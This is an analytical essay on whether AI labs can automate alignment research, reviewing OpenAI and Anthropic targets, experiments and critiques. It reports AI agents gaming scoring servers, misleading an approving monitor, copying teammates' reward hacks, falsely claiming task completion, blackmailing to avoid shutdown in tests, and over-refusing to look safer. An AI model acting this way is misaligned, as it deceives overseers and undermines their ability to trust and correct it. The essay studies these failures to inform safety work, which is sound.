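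The end of the team shows that a company can announce a plan, call it critical and then give it much less than it promised. It is little evidence of whether the research plan would have worked. With seven months left, the four-year goal looks very likely to fail. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

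### An automated researcher "in sight"

Leike moved to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where he leads the Alignment Science team. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), which looks back on 2025 and probably dates from early 2026, he wrote that the automated alignment researcher was now "in sight" and that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. He reported that Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, whereas people had written most of it at the start of 2025. Claude also read most of the transcripts and had passed the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants.

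In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they were thinking only of output, they believed the tools made each person about 11 to 33 percent more productive. That is a substantial benefit, but far less than the hundredfold increase Leike had described to Filan. The tools have improved since the poll.

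Leike also reported that newer models behaved much better in automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. He called this the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. He said researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

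The post's most important admission is that Leike's team focused its scalable oversight work on hard fuzzy tasks, on which experts may disagree, for much of 2025 and made little progress. Leike didn't know why, and he counts automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task.

He gave two reasons why this might not matter much. The first is that parts of alignment research do have a numerical score. One such score, performance gap recovered, measures how well a strong model learns from a weak supervisor. Suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model answers 80 percent correctly after training on the right answers. If the strong model reaches 75 percent after training only on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75 percent of the gap.

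Leike lists scalable oversight among the areas that this score can measure. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, classify scalable oversight as hard to supervise, unlike deception or flattery, which have public benchmarks. Both can be right, because researchers can calculate the score when they know the correct answers, but they want to use scalable oversight on questions whose answers nobody knows.

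His second reason is that decisions based on research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, take up little of his team's time. If models lack taste, they can try many ideas, and the team can keep the interesting results and have models replicate them. This would help, but somebody would still need taste at the end of the process to recognise which results are interesting. A decision that takes an hour can also determine whether the next three months of work are useful. One reader of the post replied that models make small judgements throughout their work, even when they write code, and that closely related models are likely to make the same mistakes.

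Leike didn't say when the automated researcher would arrive, and he wrote that "there is no guarantee how the future will go". "In sight" is therefore an informed opinion that can't be scored as a forecast.

### The research intern and the AI researcher

OpenAI's newer targets have dates, but they are for AI research as a whole. In October 2025, Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would have AI systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the 2028 system a "legitimate AI researcher" (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

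On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It did not specify what share of these tasks the system had to complete.

Some of the evidence measures effort. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour, but that figure would also rise if they spent more time on failed attempts. Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

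| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress, but neither row covers tasks that take a few days. Over half of the successful tasks in the longer band needed at least one human intervention in the six months before the announcement. Interns also get help, though, so a system that needs some guidance can still meet the definition. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the company wrote the definition, made the measurements and set no pass mark.

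The 2028 target is even less precise. OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision, Harvey one that handles entire projects autonomously, and Fortune (2026) one that could set its own research questions. A system could fit the first description without fitting the other two. The agents are still far from setting their own research questions, since high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what they wrote in August 2026.

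Reaching the 2028 target would not show that OpenAI had automated alignment research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". But Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. A model could therefore become excellent at making AI more capable, which has many clear measures, while its judgement about alignment lagged behind. OpenAI does not promise success on alignment. It says it can't assume alignment will keep pace and does not yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely.

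### Which promises can be scored

| Promise | Deadline | Main hedge | What would settle it | Does the measure exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment:* solve the core technical challenges for superintelligence (OpenAI, 2023) | Mid-2027 | No guarantee of success | Agreement among independent experts | No agreed procedure |
| *Alignment:* mostly finish an automated alignment researcher (Leike, 2023) | Mid-2026 | Only if models are capable enough | Comparison with human researchers across the whole job | Only for some tasks |
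| *Alignment:* give the problem 20% of existing computing power (OpenAI, 2023) | Mid-2027 | None, but no schedule | OpenAI's records | Yes, but not public |
| *Alignment:* an automated researcher is "in sight" (Leike, 2026) | None | Taste may be a bottleneck | The same comparison with human researchers | Only for some tasks |
| *AI research:* a research intern (OpenAI, 2025) | September 2026 | Works under human direction | Success rate on tasks lasting days | Partly, within OpenAI |
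| *AI research:* an automated AI researcher (OpenAI, 2025) | March 2028 | Development may slow or stop for safety | Whole projects that outside experts judge | No published test |

On the available evidence, Leike missed his mid-2026 date. A few months before it, he described the automated researcher as in sight, not mostly finished, and in September OpenAI claimed to have only an automated research intern. His condition about capable models leaves some room to argue that he didn't miss it. A fairer test of the next such promise would give human and AI researchers the same open alignment problems, have a panel judge the results without knowing who produced them, and check a year later which methods still worked on stronger models.

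These promises are worded more carefully than Gates's was in 2004. Like Gates, OpenAI used the word "solve" in 2023, but it admitted in the same announcement that it might fail. Since then the goal has become more modest. Leike now writes that his team's job is to build a model that is as good as the team at alignment research and that people can trust to do it, rather than to align superintelligence directly. OpenAI talks about building an automated researcher and working with it on alignment. These are promises that a tool will work, like Zuckerberg's promise about hate speech, whereas the 2023 goal was closer to a promise to solve the whole problem. The newer promises are more realistic, but a developer could keep them and still not know how to control a superintelligence.

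## What have automated alignment researchers achieved so far?

Anthropic has run two large experiments in which copies of its Claude models did alignment research with little human help. People chose the problem and a numerical score for it, and the agents looked for ways to raise the score. In both experiments, the agents raised it further than human researchers had. This is good evidence that automated researchers work on problems with a trustworthy score, but there is much less evidence that they have made any AI product safer.

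### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) described a small-scale version of this problem, in which a small language model stood in for the human supervisor and a model about eight times its size stood in for the more capable AI. The small model labelled examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and got some wrong. The larger model then had to learn the task from these labels without copying the mistakes.

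The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), which Leike had given as an example of a numerical score for alignment research:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and C is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the earlier example, where W was 60 percent and C was 80 percent, the humans' best method would bring the strong model to 64.6 percent and the agents' best to 79.4 percent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

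Each agent had its own workspace and shared findings and code with the others. It could submit its test answers to a server as often as it liked and receive a PGR score each time. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human baseline. They also did worse with a fixed workflow, because it had them run full experiments before they had tested an idea on a small scale.

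The figure of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents had unlimited submissions and were in effect choosing their methods by their results on the test questions. Performance on other tasks is a better guide, so the researchers tested two of the agents' methods, developed on chatbot replies, on checking mathematical answers and computer programs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

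### Ten failures with public benchmarks

Chen and colleagues asked agents to train bad behaviour out of models, a job closer to what AI companies do before a release. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to help with something harmful). For each failure, they picked a small open model with plenty of room for improvement.

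The work went in a loop:

1. Four "librarian" agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, each chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
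5. A separate program tested the trained model and posted its score where all five agents could see it.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40 percent, although the ordinary average is 57 percent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

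Anthropic reports that by this measure the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. To check that the agents had not just learned to pass particular tests, Chen and colleagues hid from them an additional benchmark for each failure, which tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a new setting. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the new setting was one where the model used software tools. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

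The researchers then audited the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. The agents' methods improved the ratings for almost every failure, but by very different amounts. The rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception, although the agents' best method in the deception run had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the top method, despite its lower benchmark score.

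Several varied benchmarks turned out to be essential. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to guide it, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent and minus 12 percent of the gap, so on the second it did worse than no training at all.

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, much as a spam filter can catch more spam by blocking more legitimate mail. In jailbreak experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95 percent of the gap, compared with 43 percent for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests.

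The checks on general ability were looser. Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be treated as noise, because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Still, drops in all ten runs are hard to attribute to chance, even though some runs shared a starting model.

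The researchers' claims became more careful between versions of the paper. They titled an earlier version *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers for a total of 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

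The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The humans submitted one written proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents could test a method, see its score and improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the method's true value.

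Anthropic's headline figures for deception make the agents' advantage over humans look larger than it was. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. That means the best human proposal closed between 62 and 71 percent of the gap, depending on whether Anthropic meant 20 percent or 20 percentage points.

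That idea and the agents' winning method were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gave without it. Among other refinements, the agents added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, which taught the model to correct false statements instead of contradicting everything. An experienced researcher with a chance to test and revise might well have found something similar, so the result is better evidence of the value of easy iteration than of superior insight.

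In April, too, the two human researchers had less opportunity than the agents. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they had about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' time.

Still, an AI company cares about value for money as well as who would win a fair contest. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, and produced a series of tested methods. Human guidance didn't add much. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

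### How often the agents cheated

In the April experiment, the agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematical question was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, which made the teacher irrelevant. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. Limiting submissions stopped it only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

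Chen and colleagues closed some of these routes to cheating in the second experiment. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and they never saw the test questions. The hidden benchmark was stored in a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. Afterwards, a monitor checked the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. Opus confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4 percent of the total, and the researchers excluded them.

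In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one cheat, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The 2.4 percent counts only the cheating that the monitor found. If the monitor caught 60 percent of the cheating, the true rate would be 4 percent. The agents and the final reviewer were also the same model, so they may have shared blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models. Researchers could estimate how much cheating the monitor catches by planting known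 cheats in a sample of transcripts.

### Research without a score

Both experiments came from Anthropic, which released the code, but no outside group appears to have published a replication. Other developers have reported similar results on other tasks with a clear score, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. The best independent evidence on open-ended research is much less favourable.

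In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had outperformed 28 researchers in Anthropic's experiment. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who had written the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

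The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the papers the agents wrote, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts dozens of times, but the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, and they left more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

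Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. But a second system, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. More capable models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them. Their results still suggest that Opus 4.8 did so well for Anthropic partly because it could use a score to see when an idea had failed, and much alignment research has no such score.

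Reviewers who see only the finished paper can also miss weak research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined papers that three AI agents produced in 13 areas of computer science. One agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, the model from Anthropic's April experiment. The papers could look competitive in reviews based only on the manuscript. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had an advantage because they had spent months on the same question.

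OpenAI's figures cover everyday research work. Agents succeeded at 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and their success varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks involving writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. People can test code, so a clear test of success is evidently not enough to make a task easy for agents.

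A success rate of 46 percent is useful when someone can spot the failures and try again, but much less useful for a long unsupervised project. If a project has five such steps that must all succeed the first time, and failures are independent, an agent would finish about 2 percent of projects. An agent that can recognise a failed step can repeat it and do far better, which is another reason a reliable score matters. The 46 percent figure is OpenAI's estimate for its own work, most of which is not alignment research.

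### Has any AI product become safer?

At the second level of success, people would encounter less deception, sycophancy or other misbehaviour from the AI systems they use. Anthropic has tried the agents' methods on its own models twice.

In April, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The method estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and uses the strong model's preferences to correct its labels. On Anthropic's data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers had tried only one simple way of eliciting them, so a better version might work. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for it, well below the record of 0.97. The best method may therefore still be untested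 at that scale.

The second trial was more successful. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score in Petri audits. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72 percent.

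This is impressive for so little data, and it resembles the plan of having each model align its successor. But Sonnet 5 picked its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the 65 percent, so that figure is probably a little high. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure has to prepare a model for everything users might do, while the trial covered ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which a model usually needs before release.

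The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released had gone through the company's own alignment training, so the trial is not evidence that any user was better off. Agents may already have improved some products in ways that companies haven't published. To find out, a company could give randomly chosen users a model trained with an agent's method and everyone else the usual model. It could then have people label a sample of conversations from each group, as Facebook does with posts. This would be easier than switching off a fraud detector, because nobody would lose existing protection.

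The third level is even further away. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and rare failures are easy to miss. In the experiments on larger models, each audit covered 548 conversations. If a failure occurred once in 100,000 conversations, an audit would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including it, unless the auditor provoked it. The same failure would occur about ten times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

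The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training session took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and the agents would test far fewer ideas if every test took a week. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

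## Is alignment research like spam, moderation and fraud?

Some parts of it are. An agent that trains sycophancy out of a small model has benchmarks to aim at, much as Graham's filter had a collection of known spam. Someone deciding whether a new, more capable model is safe has no such collection, and a wrong decision could do far more damage than a missed email. Six features that affected how well automation worked in the older cases are useful for comparison:

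| Feature | Spam | Hate speech | Payment fraud | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting opponent | Spammers | Users who invent code words | Criminals | None unless a model schemes, though training can have a similar effect |
| Measurable outcome | Mostly | Reviewers disagree | Mostly, since victims complain | For known failures, but not for future systems |
| Learning from failures | Daily | Daily | Daily | With today's models, perhaps not with far stronger ones |
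| Who bears the cost of error | Users and mail providers | Users | Banks or customers, depending on the rules | The developer in part, and possibly everyone |
| Correlated errors | Fewer when filters use different evidence | One model can repeat a mistake across a platform | Likely where banks share software | Likely among similar models and agents that share work |
| Can people check the work? | Yes | Yes, with disputes | Yes, by asking the customer | Mostly, for now |

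### A model that isn't scheming is not a spammer

Spammers and fraudsters study a defence to get around it. An AI model might do the same if it were scheming, which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A model that isn't scheming can still make mistakes or cheat on a task, but it has no long-term plan to defeat its supervisors. A spammer might send more messages to get past a better filter, but such a model has no reason to make twenty times as many errors because reviewers have become stricter.

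Developers can also retrain a model, whereas a filter leaves the spammer as determined as before. Leike recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that most of the models that worried him in early 2025 would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training examples and feedback aimed at this kind of behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate fell to essentially zero.

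A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Leike's team found training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. The model then recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less, so the team concluded that test recognition explained little of the improvement. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned".

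However, training can have some of the same effects as an opponent. Bowers expected spammers to test their drafts against a filter and send only those that passed. Training on human approval similarly rewards whatever reviewers accept, including errors they fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will therefore be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose a model's research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They catch 82 errors and miss 18. If training then reduces each type of error by the share that reviewers catch, 9 obvious and 9 subtle errors remain, of which reviewers catch 9 and miss 9. The errors they see have fallen by 89 percent and the errors they miss by only half, so the research has improved much less than it appears to them. If training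 had instead taught the model to turn many of its obvious errors into subtle ones, reviewers would have missed more errors than before.

### How honest research could reach a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could fail badly even if no model schemes. In their account, as in Leike's plan, each AI agent helps align a more capable successor. Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developers put Agent N+1 to work.

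Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case where the researchers wrongly believe they have aligned the next agent. If the researchers instead find no way to align it, they at least know they have failed.

Their argument starts with the tasks that go into a safety assessment. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People agree on whether a picture contains a bus, for example, even if they can't write down a rule. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, and a safety assessment depends on at least two of these. One is working out what indirect tests show. Researchers can't safely give a possibly misaligned system the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they use honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal states, and have to judge how relevant the results are. The other is combining many such results into one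 probability.

Agents learn these tasks from people's flawed judgements, so they learn some of the flaws too. They may also make mistakes that no human would. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can produce more papers than people have time to review carefully, and a method for aligning a superintelligence might eventually depend on concepts that people can't understand.

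Current models do make the kind of errors the argument depends on. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29 percent of the time. Because people detected these errors, the figures are weak evidence for the more worrying claim that careful reviewers will miss the errors that matter.

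Combining evidence can go wrong even when no individual paper is wrong. Suppose researchers start with even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming. They run ten experiments, each of which a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the experiments are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and a scheming model would pass every experiment. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9 percent, more than 90 times as high. Ninety more passes in experiments based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

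In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. That belief harmed nobody. But developers might release an AI system because of an overconfident safety assessment, and discover the mistake only from how the system then behaves.

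The argument is mostly theoretical, and there are two good replies to it. The first is that people who know AI-written research contains hidden errors may trust it less, so a thousand papers might persuade them no more than ten good ones would. That would make progress slow without making anyone overconfident. The second is that people working without AI would also have to combine indirect evidence about a system they can't safely test. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and argue only that automation makes the errors harder to find. If even careful human researchers couldn't produce a reliable assessment, that would be a reason not to build the system.

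Researchers could measure how well reviewers spot the errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan to give AI safety researchers faulty work without warning them, though its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work and has stopped pursuing it. Neither proposal has produced results.

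### Automating the checkable research first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He also regards the difficulty of evaluating research as a central obstacle, but he thinks it varies greatly between kinds of research:

- Some work has a number to improve, such as how often a model flatters its users.
- Some work resembles ordinary science. Researchers run experiments, interpret the results and test the predictions that follow.
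- Conceptual work, such as devising an overall safety strategy, has no experiment or formal proof to settle disputes, so people can only think and argue about it.

People have evaluated ordinary science well but have often failed to settle philosophical and political arguments. Carlsmith therefore suggests first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, how its behaviour carries over to new situations and how to read its internal states. The results would help people judge whether to trust AI with conceptual work.

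Like Leike, he notes that the first automated researcher only has to match top human experts. A large team of average online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if the job were split into small pieces. Alignment experts judging work at their own level are in a much better position. But they would not have good reason to believe, as they do with human colleagues, that the automated researcher is trying to do the research well.

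The evidence since 2025 supports part of this plan. Anthropic's agents did well on problems where the goal was to improve a numerical score. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions, which are closer to ordinary science. The two resulting papers were poor, but expert reviewers recognized this, so the obstacle in those cases was the agents' ability rather than evaluation. More capable agents may write better papers, but their mistakes may also be harder to spot.

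Formal proof has a similar limit. A computer can check every step of a proof too long for anyone to read, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem describes what people care about, for example whether a mathematical definition of "honest" captures honesty.

Carlsmith disagrees most with Bowkis and colleagues about the final safety assessment. He concedes that turning varied evidence into an estimate of risk is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of it themselves to build a trustworthy human-level automated researcher. He points out that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mainly through research they could test. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make serious errors in such an assessment even if they write it themselves. The rocket comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because engineers could lose many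 rockets before building a reliable one.

Carlsmith is optimistic only to a degree. He thinks failure is "worryingly plausible", and some of the causes he lists are mundane, such as too little data, computing power, staff or time. If the models turned out to be schemers, he would consider using them only for work that people could check very reliably, and only temporarily.

### Errors that spread between agents

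AI reviewers often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, when all nine AI judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99 percent of the time. The panel was worth only about two independent votes. Human annotators share mistakes too, but they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

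Looking inside the models doesn't remove the problem. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal states instead of their answers, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. It fell because the readings were more accurate, but the errors were still at least as correlated. The researchers also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of data but only 64 to 66 percent of the time on new kinds, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

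Agents working together can also copy errors from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each one.

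These results all come from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
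| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no verdict and the same warning | 20% |

If four agents working alone cheated independently, all four would cheat on about one problem in 40,000. But if one agent's cheat is in the record as accepted, and each of three teammates who read it cheats 94 percent of the time, all three would cheat about 83 percent of the time. A team of agents can therefore provide much less independent checking than tests of single agents suggest.

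Cheating can also start inside a team. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, and many cited it in their written reasoning. They may also have used the record to learn a method that worked, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats.

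Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each and no verdicts on anyone's work. Each agent could see the previous programs of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Overall cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings.

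The spread of cheating had limits. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem (70 percent versus 32 percent), but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so the ranking of developers may depend on the model and the task.

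All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a known fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But cheats can also spread without being planted. Import AI (2026) describes 100 Google DeepMind agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the scoring system, and the exploit spread through a shared library.

Anthropic's alignment agents also shared their scores, so an undetected cheat could have spread among them in the same way. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and Anthropic checked the results of its second experiment against a hidden benchmark. But if a whole team adopts a mistaken idea of honesty, its members may agree with one another and pass every test.

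### Learning from failures

Spam filters fail every day, and users report the failures. Engineers can then fix the filter before the same trick does much more damage. AI developers now learn from failures in the same way, as in the blackmail tests. It is unclear whether they can keep doing so as models become more powerful.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains why alignment may be at a disadvantage. It is often hard to get feedback that is both safe and direct. To train an AI system to make money, a developer could first score it on imaginary trades, then on real trades, and finally on the value of a company it runs. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but the developer could survive a failure on even the last. The equivalent final test for alignment would be to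 release a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests may not measure what matters.

A spam filter that missed 1 percent of spam would be good. But if the safety assessment of each generation of models carries a 1 percent chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake over 20 generations is about 18 percent, assuming the mistakes are independent.

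Leike reasonably answers that he expects models to become human-level alignment researchers through many small improvements, so developers can improve their safeguards along the way. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures are more likely to be small enough to survive and learn from. The note treats this as one of the main points of disagreement, along with how far lessons from today's models will apply to superhuman ones.

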